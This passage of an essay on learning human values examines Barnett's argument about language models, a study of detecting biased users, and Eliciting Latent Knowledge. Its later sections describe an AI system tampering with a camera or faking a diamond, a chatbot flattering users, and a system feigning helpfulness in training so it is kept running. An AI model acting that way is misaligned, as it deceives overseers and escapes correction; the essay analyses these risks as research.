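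Better prediction might still help indirectly, if psychologists could use it to discover how people reach decisions. Binz and colleagues hope that models like Centaur will guide new theories of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and so leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Even if such models did lead to a theory of how people decide, it would describe how the planner works, and someone would still have to say which parts of that process count as faults.

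### What text adds to behaviour

The text that language models learn from gives a better reason for optimism than predictive accuracy does. People often write about what others want and where they went wrong. A novelist explains that a character lied out of fear, and an advice columnist tells a reader that they miss having company more than they miss their former husband. Such writing separates people's goals from their mistakes, which a record of their choices does not do.

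Christiano's table also contains such sentences, as things that people would say or write, but it has no instruction to believe them. A developer can supply that instruction by asking a language model whether somebody made a mistake and accepting the answer. This is a normative assumption like those discussed earlier, but it is very convenient. Nobody has to write down the model of human error that Christiano thought would be so hard to produce, because the training text already contains millions of people's attempts to describe such errors.

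The same idea bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity, which excluded programming languages with an account of human psychology built in. A trained language model is rather like one of those languages. "Whatever most people would say the office worker wants" would be an enormous program if written from scratch, but one sentence is enough to ask a language model for it. Their theorem still holds, since the extra information comes from the writers and from the decision to trust them, but that information is now easy to use.

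Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, made the best-known version of this argument. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. He distinguished three achievements:

- a system understands human values, though it might lie about them or stay silent;
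- people have a function they can consult, which tells them how good any outcome is;
- a system cares about making that function's value high.

Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected the function to be hard to obtain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had written about someone who wishes for their mother, trapped in a burning building, to be further from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish leaves out her safety, her health and everything else the person cares about. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", which is close to Christiano's problem.

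Barnett argued that by 2023 GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person, and could do so in words anyone could read. It generally did what people meant when they expressed themselves badly. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model how good an outcome was and use the answer as a value function about as good as a human's judgement. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or had completely solved the problem of specifying them.

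Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had always thought the hard part was shaping what a system prefers, and that complex values make this harder because more has to go exactly right. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. His point was that people now had a usable function, well before any superintelligence existed.

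Barnett's argument is stronger on Christiano's easy problem, which doesn't require a machine to act on what it finds. A language model that answers questions about what someone wants could count as a reasonable representation of those wants.

A different objection is harder to dismiss. One participant in the discussion pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short recipe for a value function, and nobody thinks that telephones solved the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can take in all the details and could even be part of the system that makes the decision. That is a large practical advantage, but it doesn't help in a thought experiment with unlimited computation. There, a machine could already look up the person's answer to any question, and the remaining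 problem is whether the answers are right.

### Tests on biased users

Most people would have given the same sensible answers to ethical questions as GPT-4, so its answers don't show whether more capable AI makes the problem easier. A stricter test would be to show a model someone's flawed behaviour and see whether it could identify the flaw. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Observation to Intervention*, using simulated users and a small language model, Qwen3-4B.

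Their users repeatedly choose among options that either succeed or fail, and learn from experience which is best. Some of them misperceive the results. Suppose a biased user sees a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ then seems to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

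Suppose two slot machines pay out 60% and 20% of the time, and a badly confused user has $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$. To this user, the better machine seems to pay out $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 50\%$ of the time, and the worse one $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 70\%$, so the user will come to favour the worse machine. A clear-sighted user who started with the same beliefs and learned in the same way, but whose machines really paid out 50% and 70% of the time, would make every sequence of choices with exactly the same probability as the confused user.

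The theorem guarantees that an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than chance at identifying which user is biased, however long they watch. We can therefore infer little about Qwen3-4B from its accuracy of between 49% and 51%.

The researchers then considered users with confirmation bias, who are more likely to misread a failure when they feel confident. The observer could make a user's chosen option fail. A user without this bias soon gives up on an option that keeps failing, while a biased user mistakes the failures for successes and keeps choosing it. In simulations, an ideal observer who could also force the user to keep choosing the option correctly identified 95% of users after about 16 failures.

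Qwen3-4B was given up to 256 rounds of the same kind of evidence, and its yes-or-no verdicts on whether a user was biased were right only 68% of the time. Its stated confidence was more informative. After 50 rounds, it was more confident that a randomly chosen biased user was biased than that a randomly chosen clear-sighted one was 92% of the time. The model had detected most of the difference between the two groups but was poor at choosing how high its confidence should be before it called a user biased. When users could choose freely, its verdicts were right 55% of the time.

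This is evidence that a language model can use a well-designed experiment to detect a bias, and a larger model would probably do better. But every simulated user wanted successes, so the model never had to work out anyone's goal. The observer also couldn't see the results of the users' choices. Christiano's table records what people observe, so it would show that a user kept playing a machine that kept failing, but not whether the user was misreading the failures or liked that machine. No one could run such an experiment on real people in ordinary life, either. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive, and that observers should never fabricate results.

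In tests of Chiron, Ye and colleagues compared several models' estimates of real people's personality and mood, such as how anxious they were, with those people's own reports. The tests did not cover goals. The correlations were 0.32–0.35 for leading general-purpose models and 0.39 for Chiron. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. The reports may be wrong, but the result gives no reason to think that current models can tell what is in an individual's mind from a sample of their writing.

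### Whose judgements a model learns

The case for language models depends on people sharing the same judgements, but the 1984 comparison of Americans and Indians showed that they don't share all of them. A model trained on conflicting explanations of the same behaviour has to favour one, mix them, or infer which one suits the person in question.

Training seems to push models towards the most common view. Ye and colleagues write that developers reward answers that annotators consider helpful or socially desirable, and that pooling many annotators' ratings favours the preferences of the majority over those of minorities and individuals. They also cite studies that found a Western bias in how language models assess people.

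Suppose seven people in ten think that someone who gives away most of their income is making a mistake. A model that gives the most common answer will call it a mistake every time, even when the donor has thought about it for years and has no regrets. Christiano asked what "that human" wants, and the majority's answer is wrong for this donor. The model could improve by considering the donor's own account, but then it needs a rule for when to believe the donor and when to believe everyone else.

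General-purpose models also tend to exaggerate people's socially desirable traits and understate the differences between people, according to research reviewed by Ye and colleagues. Lewis's principle of charity has a similar weakness, though it does little harm to people with conventional goals.

### Where people judge badly

A language model trained only on European medical writing from 1700 would have learned that bleeding a feverish patient was good care, because nearly every author agreed that it was. A more capable system might detect from the records that bled patients died more often. It could then correct the error without changing anyone's goal, since doctors and patients both wanted recovery. It is much harder to see what would correct a shared error about which goals matter, because there is no equivalent of the death rate to check them against.

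Barnett thought it unreasonable to require better than human moral judgement before calling the problem solved. He may be right about avoiding obvious disasters, since an average person knows that the mother should leave the building alive. But Christiano wanted machines to do better than experts at tasks such as designing a city, and an average person may judge a plan no better than the planners do.

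One could ask a model what people would say if they were wiser. A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that someone would first have to define "wiser". People use the word inconsistently, and the training text contains no examples of what these wiser people would say, because they have never existed. A more capable model might choose a better interpretation, but we would be relying on it to pick the one we wanted.

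It is also hard to train a model to give its own best answer rather than a human one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. To predict the misleading video correctly, the system must in some sense represent what really happened.

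People would therefore like to train a "reporter", an added component that uses the system's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can provide correct training answers only for scenes they understand, and training on those answers could produce either of two different reporters. A "direct translator" converts what the system represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but differ when the video misleads everyone.

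Training may favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong because they can't see everything in the scene. The direct translator's answers won't match those 20 labels, while the human simulator's answers will match all 1,000, so the simulator scores higher. Even with perfect labels, the two would score equally.

The same problem could arise if the question about the diamond were replaced with "Would this ring road give residents what they want?" A model trained on human answers may learn to report what people would think of the plan. If planners always underestimate the traffic that a new road attracts, the model could approve the road even though its own traffic forecast was accurate.

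The problem is worse for goals than for diamonds. The question Christiano and colleagues chose about the diamond has a plain factual answer, so it is clear what the direct translator should report. But a system might predict people perfectly, as a table of their behaviour could, without representing that behaviour as a combination of goals and mistakes. The direct translator would then have no representation of goals to report, and the human simulator's answer might be the only one available.

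### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Yudkowsky's objection applies again when someone wants to use the answer. A system might describe a person's goals accurately but pursue something else. For example, a chatbot could identify flattery as bad for someone and still flatter them because users had rewarded flattery.

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one participant explained why understanding might come more easily than good intentions. False beliefs cause a system to fail at its tasks. If it reasons badly about chemistry, its experiments fail, and the same faults will probably damage its work in other subjects. But a system can be an excellent chemist while caring nothing for human welfare. Greater capability therefore improves a system's knowledge of what people want as a by-product, without making it care about what they want.

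Another participant replied that this depends on how developers train the system. If half of its training examples penalise bad conduct, the system is penalised as much for bad conduct as for factual errors, and developers can make increasingly fine corrections as it improves. A third questioned how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none of its own. When people use a system by asking it to do things, predicting a helpful answer is nearly the same as giving one.

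The reply to the point about training was that a system could do well in it for the wrong reason. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might conclude that pleasing its trainers is the best way to be left running. It would then behave in training exactly like a system whose goal was to help, so training would never penalise its real goal.

This is Christiano's problem with the roles reversed. The developers watch a machine's behaviour and have to infer its goal, but more than one goal fits everything they have seen. Their one advantage over anyone studying a person is that they can read and alter every number inside the machine. One commenter argued that this makes AI systems "white boxes". Another answered that access to the numbers is different from understanding how they produce an answer, and until developers understand that, they are much like someone who can see every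 step of Alice's poker program but has to guess what its variables mean.
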